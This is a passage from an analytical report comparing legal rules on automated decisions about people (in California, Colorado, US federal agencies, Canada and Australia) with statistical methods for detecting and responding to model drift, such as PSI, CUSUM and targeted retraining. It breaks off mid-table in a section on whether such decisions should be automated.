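The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The agency adopted them under the state's consumer privacy law, which protects job applicants and employees as well as customers. A business that already uses the technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. It must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how the technology contributed to a decision and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

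A business owes none of this if a person is sufficiently involved. According to the National Law Review, the regulations cover only technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* summarises what involvement means. The reviewer must:

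- know how to interpret and use the output;
- analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

In the hiring example, the manager who saw only a score of 61 would fail the second condition, so the Tuesday applicant would be entitled to notice and an explanation. If the manager had also read the CV before rejecting her, the employer would fall outside the definition and she would lose both rights, even though the supplier had replaced the model the day before. The UK's test has the same weakness.

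An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency would have avoided this by also covering technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The agency removed that wording and the draft's references to artificial intelligence. One commenter worried that companies would now describe their algorithms as AI and claim an exemption. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making. Under that definition, calling an algorithm AI would not exempt it, but a job applicant would still not be covered if a manager read her CV.

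A business does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. An employer does not have to offer either the opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided that the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Drift could in principle defeat this second exception, because a tool that once worked may no longer do so, but an applicant would find that very hard to show.

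The risk assessment is the duty that comes closest to dealing with drift. A business must complete one before it uses the technology for significant decisions, review it at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change in the processing. A supplier's new model could easily count as a material change. It is less clear whether a change in who applies would count, since the business is still processing data in the same way.

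The regulations mention lending, but they are of limited use to a refused borrower because California's privacy law exempts personal information that financial companies handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. This exemption covers most of what a bank knows about a loan applicant.

### Corroborating a dismissal

From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will give workers facing discipline or dismissal a different protection. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists it as Chapter 859 of that year's statutes. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, they must have a person review the decision and must notify the worker.

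The reviewer has to investigate independently and corroborate the decision. Allwork.Space, a workplace news site, listed managerial evaluations and personnel records among the evidence a reviewer could use. The California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that also barred an employer from using an output to discipline or dismiss a worker if the employer could not corroborate the output, or if the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

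Corroborating a score is a better defence against drift than reading it carefully, because the reviewer has to look at evidence the model did not produce. Suppose a warehouse moves its heaviest goods to the far end of the building. A model that compares each worker's pace with last year's figures starts to flag the people who work there. A reviewer who checks the shift rota can see why they have slowed down. If she checks only the scanner records from which the model calculated the score, they will match it, and she may dismiss someone who slowed down because of where they were working.

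SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", and employers have a reason to read it narrowly. If a manager dismisses someone after seeing a productivity score, a supervisor's complaint and an attendance record, the employer could argue that the score was one factor among three. The worker could reply that the manager would never have opened the file without the score. Both may be right, and the act does not settle which fact matters more.

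These rules do not cover job applicants, and extending corroboration to them would be difficult because an employer has years of records on its own staff but little independent evidence about an applicant.

### Colorado drops its impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 act would have required much more of deployers. They would have had to assess a high-risk system's impact every year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification, and to check every year that the system was not discriminating. The legislature postponed these duties, then replaced the act before they took effect. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* describes the replacement, SB 26-189, as a move away from broad governance and impact assessments towards disclosure, explanation, correction and human review.

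A yearly check could have revealed some fairness drift even where nobody had changed the model. In the earlier example of a benefit office, after fraud fell in one group, most of the people the office flagged in that group were honest claimants. A deployer might have noticed this in a yearly check, but the new act does not require deployers to look at each group's results.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had also challenged the 2024 act in court, and the company and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a stay of enforcement. A federal court granted the stay on 27 April 2026, according to the National Law Review. The legislature passed the new act, SB 26-189, on 9 May. According to the same article, many of xAI's claims are moot because the new act drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination that the company had attacked.

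### What a Colorado supplier must announce

SB 26-189 applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers a system if its output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome. That is a much lower threshold than California's, and the act would still cover a decision in which a loan officer weighs a score properly.

The act requires suppliers to announce changes to deployers, a duty that Facchini did not find in any of the provider contracts in the audit of language models. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a material update as a new version, patch or other change that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. The definition includes changes to model parameters and default settings but excludes routine maintenance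 and bug fixes, unless they have such an effect. The developer may publish the details in release notes if it notifies each deployer directly that the notes exist.

An update that lowers a CV's score from 74 to 61 should qualify. The supplier would therefore have to tell the employer "within a reasonable time", but the act does not require advance notice. The employer could reject the Tuesday applicant before learning about the new model. Once it learned of the change, it would have no express duty to retest the tool or to look again at the people it had rejected.

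Another gap affects tools built on another company's model. Developers owe these notices only to deployers, and only for systems that they marketed, sold or configured for important decisions, or supplied under a contract for that use. The company that sells the CV tool would have to notify the employer, but the company that supplies the general-purpose language model inside it may not have to notify anyone. The seller might then miss a change to the model, and it has no duty to notify the employer if it neither knew nor should have known that the scores would change.

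The employer has 30 days after the rejection to give the applicant a plain description of the tool's part in the decision. It must also give her a simple way to request the tool's name, version number and developer, as far as the developer has supplied them. She could then find out which version scored her, but not that the previous version would have scored her 13 points higher. Both companies must keep records for three years. The developer's records must include version identifiers and changelogs, which an investigator could use to reconstruct what happened.

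### Review "to the extent commercially reasonable"

The applicant can also ask for a human review. Colorado requires the reviewer to have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, to be trained for the review, and to consider the relevant primary evidence available. The reviewer needs enough information to understand the system's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output, and must not "default to the system output". The EU's AI Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, whereas in Colorado a review is not meaningful if the reviewer gives in to that bias.

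A recent measurement of the system's errors would fit naturally among its material limitations. The developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, but it may not know how its tool performs on this employer's applicants, and the act does not require the employer to measure that.

The deployer must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" (Holland & Knight, 2026). The act does not define the phrase, and the attorney general must adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027. What is reasonable depends largely on how many people ask for a review. In the ICO's example of 100 trainee jobs, reviewing all 9,900 rejections would take 1,650 hours. If only 5 per cent of those rejected asked, the reviews would take about 83 hours. An employer could plausibly call 1,650 hours of review unreasonable, but it would have trouble saying so about 83 hours.

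If a model drifts after an update and wrongly rejects thousands of people, and many of them ask for a review, the employer has a stronger argument that reviewing them all is too expensive. A sensible rule would treat a surge of requests as a reason to examine the model.

The act also gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, but this right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The refused borrower could use it to correct a wrong income figure but not to challenge the score of 25 per cent, which is the only error in her case.

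Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. If a violation can be fixed, he must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. For the first financial year, the legislature gave his department $46,190, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. An official working two days a week for the whole state is unlikely to compare the scores from successive versions of a hiring tool.

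People who allege discrimination can still sue under Colorado's existing laws, and the new act narrows the accountability gap in these cases. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. The act also voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other, with an exception that protects developers whose customers misuse their systems. A supplier in Workday's position could not use its standard contract to pass that liability to employers.

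### US federal agencies must look for change

The rules for US federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy across the government. It defines AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or significant effect on, for example, someone's access to credit, housing or public services. An agency can't avoid the rules for high-impact AI by adding a human reviewer, because the system would still be in that category.

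Under the memorandum, agencies must test a high-impact system before using it and complete an impact assessment that someone outside the development team has reviewed. Once the system is in use, their monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the setting where they use it. This covers both a supplier replacing a model and a population changing while the model stays the same. The US Department of Veterans Affairs score described earlier, whose flags became less reliable between 2016 and 2021, is the kind of system these rules are meant to cover, because the memorandum presumes patient risk assessment to be high-impact.

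The assessment must also set out how the agency will reassess the system after a significant modification. The definition of that term is unusually well suited to drift because it includes a change in the conditions in which an agency uses the system, if the change meaningfully alters the system's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. Suppose a federal benefit office tested its fraud model when two-thirds of its flags were correct, and now fewer than half are. The old evaluation would be misleading even though nobody had edited the model, and an official could reasonably conclude that the office had to reassess it.

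An agency that does not follow the minimum practices must stop using the system, but the memorandum leaves some room for judgement about how to apply them. Agencies test systems and conduct periodic human review "where feasible", and offer people a human review and an appeal "when appropriate". The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Limited pilot programmes are exempt. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that this policy, unlike the previous administration's, explicitly requires agencies to disclose their waivers publicly.

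The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so people harmed by an agency can't enforce it. It also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt.

These rules appear to be current, as no title on the White House list of OMB memoranda up to 24 June 2026 suggests a replacement. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, adds conditions to agencies' AI purchases. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, agencies must obtain documents from vendors on how they trained and evaluated a model, as well as a way for users to send feedback. Such documents would give an agency a baseline for measuring later changes but would not show when a change had occurred.

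### Canada's impact levels

Canada requires more human involvement in federal automated systems that could do more harm. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, even when an officer makes the final decision. Unlike the US memorandum, the directive also covers systems built from fixed rules, so it would apply to a Canadian system like Australia's Robodebt.

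Before a department launches a system, it completes a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Share of the maximum score | Likely effects of decisions | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system |
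| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person |

Good mitigation can move a system down a level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15 per cent off the system's risk score. A system that scores 55 per cent for risk would then drop from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. This is defensible if the mitigation includes good monitoring. But the department earns points for having procedures in place when it fills in the form, and those procedures may lapse later.

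The levels make sense as a way to ration officials' time, because a person has more to add when the stakes are high and the facts of a case are unusual. But they are a poor guide to where drift is likely, and a Level II system can make minor wrong decisions about a great many people without an official seeing any of them. The directive therefore also requires departments to monitor the outcomes of their systems on a schedule, to guard against unintended results.

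The Government of Canada's 2021 text of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to update the impact assessment only when a system's functionality or scope changed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's later wording also requires them to review and update it on a schedule. The scheduled reviews matter most for drift, because the applicants can change, or a supplier can replace the model, while the system keeps doing the same job. Canada amended the directive again on 24 June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring and stronger accountability for senior officials among the improvements.

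A refused borrower gets nothing from any of this unless the lender is a federal department, since the directive does not bind private companies.

### Australia: disclosure without review

From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act require organisations to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies where a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organisation must describe the kinds of personal information it uses and the kinds of decisions involved.

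Because the duty covers programs that contribute to a person's decision, it should apply when a loan officer relies heavily on a score, though the California regulations would not. But the borrower would learn only that the lender uses a program for decisions like hers. The duty does not entitle her to an explanation of her refusal or to a review. If a supplier replaced the lender's model, the lender could leave its privacy policy unchanged as long as the policy still accurately described the kinds of data and decisions involved.

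People can already challenge many federal government decisions before the Administrative Review Tribunal, which looks at the case afresh and can substitute its own decision, whether an official or a computer made the first one. This is a stronger power than most of the reviewers above have, but it was not enough to stop Robodebt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal's predecessor, set aside debts that the government had calculated by averaging. His decisions corrected only the applicants' own debts. The department did not appeal, and it kept using averaging to raise debts against other people.

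The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the Australian government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under the framework, people would have a clear route to review, departments would explain in plain language how a process works, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended considering a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. The audit body would matter more for drift, because it could compare thousands of decisions, while a tribunal sees only the cases people bring to it.

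## The case for monitoring the model and controlling its updates

Model-risk managers at banks and machine-learning engineers also want someone to compare thousands of decisions, but they want the organisation that uses the model to do it continuously. They argue that drift is a pattern across many decisions, so a loan officer can read one file perfectly and still miss it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), a US bank regulator, and the Federal Reserve make the same distinction in joint guidance, which says the purpose of comparing forecasts with outcomes is "to test the model, not individual forecast values".

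Reading every file is also an inefficient way to look for drift. A risk team that spent 40 hours on each alarm could investigate about 40 alarms in the time it would take to review all 10,000 job applicants in the ICO's example, and every repair would help all later applicants.

This approach still needs people, whose job is to investigate alarms and, if necessary, stop the system. Under the OCC guidance, the staff who control model risk should have authority to restrict a model's use.

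Reviews of individual cases can still help show when a model needs revision. The guidance tells banks to record when staff override a model, find out why, and check whether the overrides turned out better than the model's results. If staff override the model often, or consistently improve on it, it probably needs revision. But the OCC warns that people are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. For example, a sales team paid for each loan will report questionable refusals more readily than questionable approvals.

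### Checking scores before outcomes arrive

A borrower may take months or years to default, so monitoring usually starts with the scores themselves. The lender sorts the scores from its approval tests into bands, sorts this month's scores into the same bands, and compares the shares. Analysts often summarise the difference with the population stability index (PSI). If eᵢ is the share of people in band i at approval and aᵢ is the share now, then

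PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose each of four bands held 25 per cent of applicants at approval, and applicants have since come to look safer:

| Band | At approval | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln(1.6) = 0.070 |
| Fairly low risk | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln(1.2) = 0.009 |
| Fairly high risk | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln(0.8) = 0.011 |
| Highest risk | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln(0.4) = 0.137 |
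| Total | | | about 0.23 |

Analysts customarily treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as an alarm. This lender would get no alarm, although the share of applicants in the highest-risk band has fallen by more than half. The index would also be 0.23 if the shares had moved the other way, to 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, so the lender has to look at the bands to learn whether applicants appear safer or riskier.

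The index is much worse at detecting label shift. In the earlier example, defaults halved from 20 to 10 per cent of applicants, and refusals fell from 280 to 240 per 1,000. With just two bands, refused and accepted, the index is 0.008. More bands would raise it, but only up to a point. Under label shift the scores change only because the mix of defaulters and repayers has changed, so the index for the scores cannot exceed the index for the outcomes:

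(0.10 − 0.20) × ln(0.10/0.20) + (0.90 − 0.80) × ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.081

The index will stay below 0.1, apart from random variation, no matter how finely the lender divides the scores. Yet three in four of the people it now refuses would have repaid.

The index can also give false alarms. An advertising campaign that attracts safer customers can push it above 0.25 while every score remains correct. In small groups, chance alone can raise it substantially. With ten bands and a large reference sample, a group of 90 applicants will have an average index of about 0.1 even if nothing has changed.

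Detecting a provider-side change is easier. The employer in the hiring example could keep 200 old CVs and have the supplier's tool score them every morning. The stored CVs never change, so if a CV that scored 74 on Monday scores 61 on Tuesday, the tool must have changed. The employer could catch the change before rejecting anyone based on the new scores. If the tool uses a language model whose answers vary, the employer needs to score each CV several times and compare averages. This test cannot detect a change in the people applying, because new applicants' CVs are not in the stored set.

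### Checking scores against outcomes

To find out whether the scores are still right, the lender must compare them with repayments. If 1,400 borrowers had scores between 15 and 20 per cent, with an average of 18 per cent, the lender would expect 252 to default. If 214 do, the actual rate is 15.3 per cent, which might not worry anyone.

Splitting the figures by region checks the scores' calibration by group. In the north, 178 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, against an expected 180. In the south, 36 of 400 defaulted, against an expected 72. The scores are accurate in the north but twice as high as they should be in the south. Chance would typically move the southern figure by about eight, so it can't plausibly explain a gap of 36. The check covers only borrowers the lender accepted, since refused applicants have no loan outcomes.

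The lender must also decide when a run of small differences amounts to an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It keeps a running total of the differences:

new total = max(0, old total + expected defaults − actual defaults − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and the total never falls below zero, so a run of months with fewer defaults than expected cannot offset a later rise. Suppose that each month 500 borrowers with an average score of 18 per cent reach the first anniversary of their loans. The lender expects 90 to have defaulted by then. It sets the allowance at 4 and raises an alarm when the total passes 30.

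| Month | Actual defaults | Below expectation by | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 79 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 82 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | 76 | 14 | 23 |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | 29 |
| 6 | 77 | 13 | 38 (alarm) |

The six shortfalls in a row set off the alarm, though none is remarkable by itself. Even in month 4, when the difference is largest, chance alone would produce a shortfall that big about one month in 20. A second total, with the signs reversed, would detect defaults rising above expectation.

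Lowering the limit would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. By a standard approximation, these settings give about one false alarm every 14 years. If the lender ran the same check on 100 combinations of region, age group and product, it would get about seven false alarms a year. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

Waiting a year for each month's figures is a bigger drawback. The OCC guidance therefore recommends adding "early warning" measures that start soon after a model comes into use. A lender, for example, could track missed first payments, which are known within weeks. However, a borrower who makes the first payment may still default later.

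### Finding out who is affected, and why

An alarm about average accuracy does not identify the people whose scores have become less accurate. If a model's accuracy falls from 85 to 83 per cent, the loss might be two points for everybody or 20 points for a tenth of the population. Checking one region or ethnic group at a time will miss a problem that affects, for example, only self-employed people under 30.

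Singh and colleagues designed their 2025 framework, SHIFT, to search for such groups. The user first chooses the smallest group size and the smallest loss of performance that matter. SHIFT then works in two stages, each of which treats a change in the mix of people separately from a change in the link between their features and outcomes.

In its first stage, SHIFT looks for the affected group, using data divided into two parts. To look for the effects of a changed link, for example, it uses one part to estimate how much the model's error has grown for each kind of person, and groups together the people for whom it has grown by more than the tolerance. It then uses the other part to test whether the model's error for that group has grown that much. Without the split, a search through many groups would eventually find one that looked bad by chance.

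If the test confirms the problem, SHIFT looks for the variables responsible by testing whether a change involving each variable or set of variables alone could account for the group's loss of performance. It flags any explanation that the data do not rule out. With little data, it may flag many variables, so a person has to check which of them is the real cause.

In one of the study's two main case studies, Singh and colleagues took a model that predicted unplanned readmissions at an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent, but in a group that made up 41.8 per cent of patients it fell by 15.4 per cent. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as the leading explanation, and the researchers found that these visits had been counted differently in the two hospitals' data. Once they corrected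 the count, the change in the mix of patients no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group.

In the other case, Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Nebraska to predict whether people had public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana. Retraining the whole model raised its AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730, but in one subgroup the retrained model's AUROC was 0.418, worse than guessing. An update limited to the subgroup and variables that SHIFT had identified raised the overall AUROC to 0.748. In the subgroup that retraining had harmed, the AUROC after this update was 0.664. The researchers had singled out that subgroup because the retrained model did badly there, and the margins of error were wide. The result is a good reason to check each group after retraining, but weaker evidence that targeted updates are generally better.

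Both cases compared two places rather than two dates. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, a changed link affected only one subgroup. SHIFT detected the change in 56 per cent of trials, and the two older methods detected it in 26 and 6 per cent. A lender with a few hundred borrowers from a minority group would probably miss many such changes.

### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the lender establishes that defaults have halved and nothing else has changed. It has several possible responses:

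| Response | What the lender would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Refuse people at an old score of 36 per cent instead of 20 | The scores are still wrong wherever else the lender uses them, for example to set interest rates |
| Recalibrate | Multiply everyone's odds of default by 0.444 | Does not correct the order of applicants if concept drift has changed it |
| Roll back | Return to the previous model | The older model would also assume the old default rate |
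| Refer cases to people | Have officers decide applications with scores from 20 to 36 per cent | Officers need to know what is wrong with the scores |
| Suspend the system | Stop using the score | Needs enough staff, or a simpler rule, to replace it |
| Reopen past decisions | Contact people it refused with scores from 20 to 36 per cent | Needs records of old scores, and the loan may come too late |

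The right response depends on the cause. Rollback would not help this lender, but it is ideal for an employer whose supplier has released a faulty update, if the supplier still offers the old model. Facchini's audit showed that it may not. For label shift, changing the threshold produces the same approvals and refusals as recalibrating. If defaults fell only in the south, though, either change would lead to wrong decisions about northern applicants unless the lender limited it to the south.

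The first five responses help only future applicants. To help people it has already refused, the lender must estimate when the scores went wrong, which it can do roughly from the CUSUM total. The total was last at zero just before month 1, so the shortfalls probably began then. But the borrowers counted in month 1 had taken out their loans a year earlier, and the alarm came in month 6, so the lender may need to reopen about a year and a half of refusals.

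A repair can also introduce new errors. The OCC guidance recommends testing the original and adjusted models side by side against real outcomes, and making further changes if the adjusted model does no better. It also calls for an independent review of adjustments and recalibrations.

### Choosing a response on a limited budget

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* that most monitoring raises an alarm without determining what to do next. They built a program that chooses among seven actions, each with a cost in arbitrary units. Doing nothing costs 0, requesting the true outcome of a case 0.05, recalibrating the model 0.2, handing cases to a fallback such as human review 0.3, adapting the model to recent inputs 1, rolling it back 1.5 and retraining it 12. Retraining therefore costs as much as requesting 240 outcomes. The program has a fixed budget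 for requesting outcomes and must wait a set time between retrainings and between rollbacks.

The program estimates how likely each type of drift is from changes in the inputs, the model's confidence and its calibration. It then scores each action by subtracting a penalty from the expected benefit, and chooses the action with the higher score. Suppose recalibration has a benefit of 1 unit against covariate shift and 2 against concept drift, with a penalty of 0.2, while adaptation has benefits of 3 and 0, with a penalty of 1. If the chances are 60 per cent covariate shift and 40 per cent concept drift, recalibration scores 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 and adaptation scores 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the program recalibrates the model. If the chances are 90 and 10 per cent, the scores are 0.9 and 1.7, so it adapts the model.

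A safety check limits these choices. The program draws a random sample of recent cases, obtains their true outcomes and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

upper limit = error rate in the sample + margin for chance

If the upper limit on the error rate is within the tolerance, the model may keep running. If not, the program hands cases to the fallback and schedules a rollback or retraining. For example, suppose the tolerance is 20 per cent and the model is wrong in 12 per cent of sampled cases. With a textbook margin for a single check at 95 per cent confidence, a sample of 200 gives an upper limit of 20.7 per cent, so the program must hand cases to the fallback. A sample of 400 gives 18.1 per cent, so the model can continue. Lamaakal and colleagues use a margin that stays valid however often the program checks, which requires larger samples.

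They tested the program on three streams of images whose source or character changed over time. On one, made up of tissue images from different hospitals, a system that only raised alarms detected the changes after 22 steps and the full program after 20. But the alarm-only system needed 210 steps to recover and exceeded the error tolerance 46 times, while the full program recovered in 62 steps and never exceeded it. The full program's total cost was 24.6, against 3.2 for alarms alone, 41.5 for retraining on a schedule and 58 for constant adaptation. Without the safety check, its total cost was 18.7 and it exceeded the tolerance seven times.

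The results are good evidence that an organisation should plan its response before an alarm occurs, but they are harder to apply to decisions about people. The guarantee requires a random sample of all cases with their correct labels, which researchers can get for images by looking the labels up. A lender can't get such a sample of its applicants, because it can't find out whether those it refused would have repaid. The program is also built on the assumption that handing cases over is safe and cheap, but a benefit office that suddenly had to give thousands of claims to its staff might spend more on this than on retraining. The seven actions don't include reopening past decisions, which hardly matters for an image classifier but matters more when the decisions are about people.

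### Rules on what triggers a review

An organisation that monitors its model still has to decide how large a change requires a review, and regulators answer that question differently.

| Rule | What triggers a review | Who sets the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Nothing specific | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | A substantial modification of the system | The Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Nothing specific, but the provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | The provider, in its monitoring plan |
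| US bank guidance of 2011 (withdrawn) | A year since the last review, a material change to the model, or results consistently outside set limits | Regulators set the interval and the bank set the limits |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Results outside set limits | The bank |
| US change control plans for medical devices | Whatever the plan lists | The manufacturer, subject to the regulator's review |

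Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. Suppose two districts each have a benefit fraud rate of 10 per cent, but a model sends investigators on 80 visits to the first and 20 to the second. The visits uncover eight frauds in the first district and two in the second. A model that learns from those totals will treat the first district as having four times as much fraud and send even more investigators there. The duty to limit feedback loops may not cover a provider that retrains its model by hand every few months, because such a model arguably does not continue to learn while in use.

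Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new assessment could be required if a supplier replaced a CV-scoring model, but not if loan defaults halved, because the system itself would not have changed. For most systems that assess creditworthiness or job applicants, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

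Only Article 72 deals with changes in the world outside the system. The provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, including data from deployers, to judge whether the system still complies. A provider could meet this duty with monthly calibration checks for each group or with something much weaker. The Act sets no error rate at which the provider must respond.

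Under guidance issued in 2011, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, US banks were to review each model at least once a year and set limits for acceptable error in advance. If results were consistently outside those limits, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment was "warranted". Banks were also expected to check a supplier's model against their own outcomes and to have a contingency plan in case that model became unavailable.

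The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. It keeps the principle of comparing forecasts with outcomes but sets no interval for reviews. If results fall outside the bank's own limits, changes "may be warranted". It drops the advice on overrides, side-by-side tests and contingency plans for suppliers' models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes fixed rules, generative AI and agentic AI. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

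The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The regulators planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which the new guidance does not cover.

Flexible rules have advantages, since a yearly review is too slow for a model that changes every month and wasteful for one that hardly matters. But a bank that sets its own limits will tend to base them on its own losses, and both versions of the guidance encourage this. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a bank that refuses an applicant who would have repaid loses only a small profit. The OCC's 2011 text also advised banks to be conservative when they adjusted a model. For a lender, that usually means assuming more defaults, so a cautious correction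 could lead it to refuse some creditworthy people.

**Medical devices.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to an AI device along with the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, and later changes that follow the plan need no new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a set of slides on its guidance, lists three parts of the plan. The maker describes each planned change, explains how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks, including unintended bias. The test plan should list the triggers for evaluating performance, the targets the new version must meet, and how the maker will inform users and monitor the device.

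In the FDA's example, software highlights possible cancers on a medical image. The approved plan lets the maker speed up the software as long as its sensitivity and specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy cases it classifies correctly) stay above set levels. The maker retrains the software, makes it 20 per cent faster and shows that it is still as accurate, so the maker can release the new version without another application. The plan does not mention using the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, so the maker must apply again for that change.

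Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a similar provision. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. But for most hiring and credit systems, the company that writes the plan for these changes also assesses it. The FDA, an outside body, reviews a device maker's plan before the device goes on sale and can reject a weak trigger.

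A similar plan for the CV-scoring tool might require the supplier to test each new model on stored CVs, compare selection rates for women and men, and tell employers the results before the switch. The supplier would then have had to explain the 13-point drop before Tuesday's applicants arrived. The plan would be less useful to the refused borrower, whose lender changed nothing, unless it also required a review when actual defaults differed from predicted ones. Device makers can choose not to submit a plan, but they must then apply to the FDA again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. By contrast, a company that updates a hiring tool in the United States generally needs no regulator's approval.

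## Whether decisions about people should be automated at all

Monitoring and change control begin after an organisation has decided to use a model. Critics of automation think the organisation should have to justify that decision first, and that it often could not. Defenders of wider automation reply that nobody asks loan officers or judges for the same evidence, and that their decisions may be worse than the model's.

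### Oversight as false reassurance

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Green found these texts by searching recent legislation, academic work and news coverage, so the counts describe prominent policies and may not be typical of all policies on human oversight.

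Green found that policies that rely on human oversight assume people can oversee an algorithm effectively, although most research suggests they can't. People accept wrong advice and overrule good advice, and explaining an algorithm's score to them doesn't reliably help. Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many wrong scores.

Green also finds that oversight rules make it easier to adopt bad systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts re-arrest, when sentencing offenders. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, but thought judges' discretion would deal with them. It upheld the sentence in the case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to consult a score that can't change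 the sentence, and that the court's worries remain if it can.

Such rules also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the suppliers had more control over its use than the detectives did.

Green would therefore require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given the stakes:

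| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
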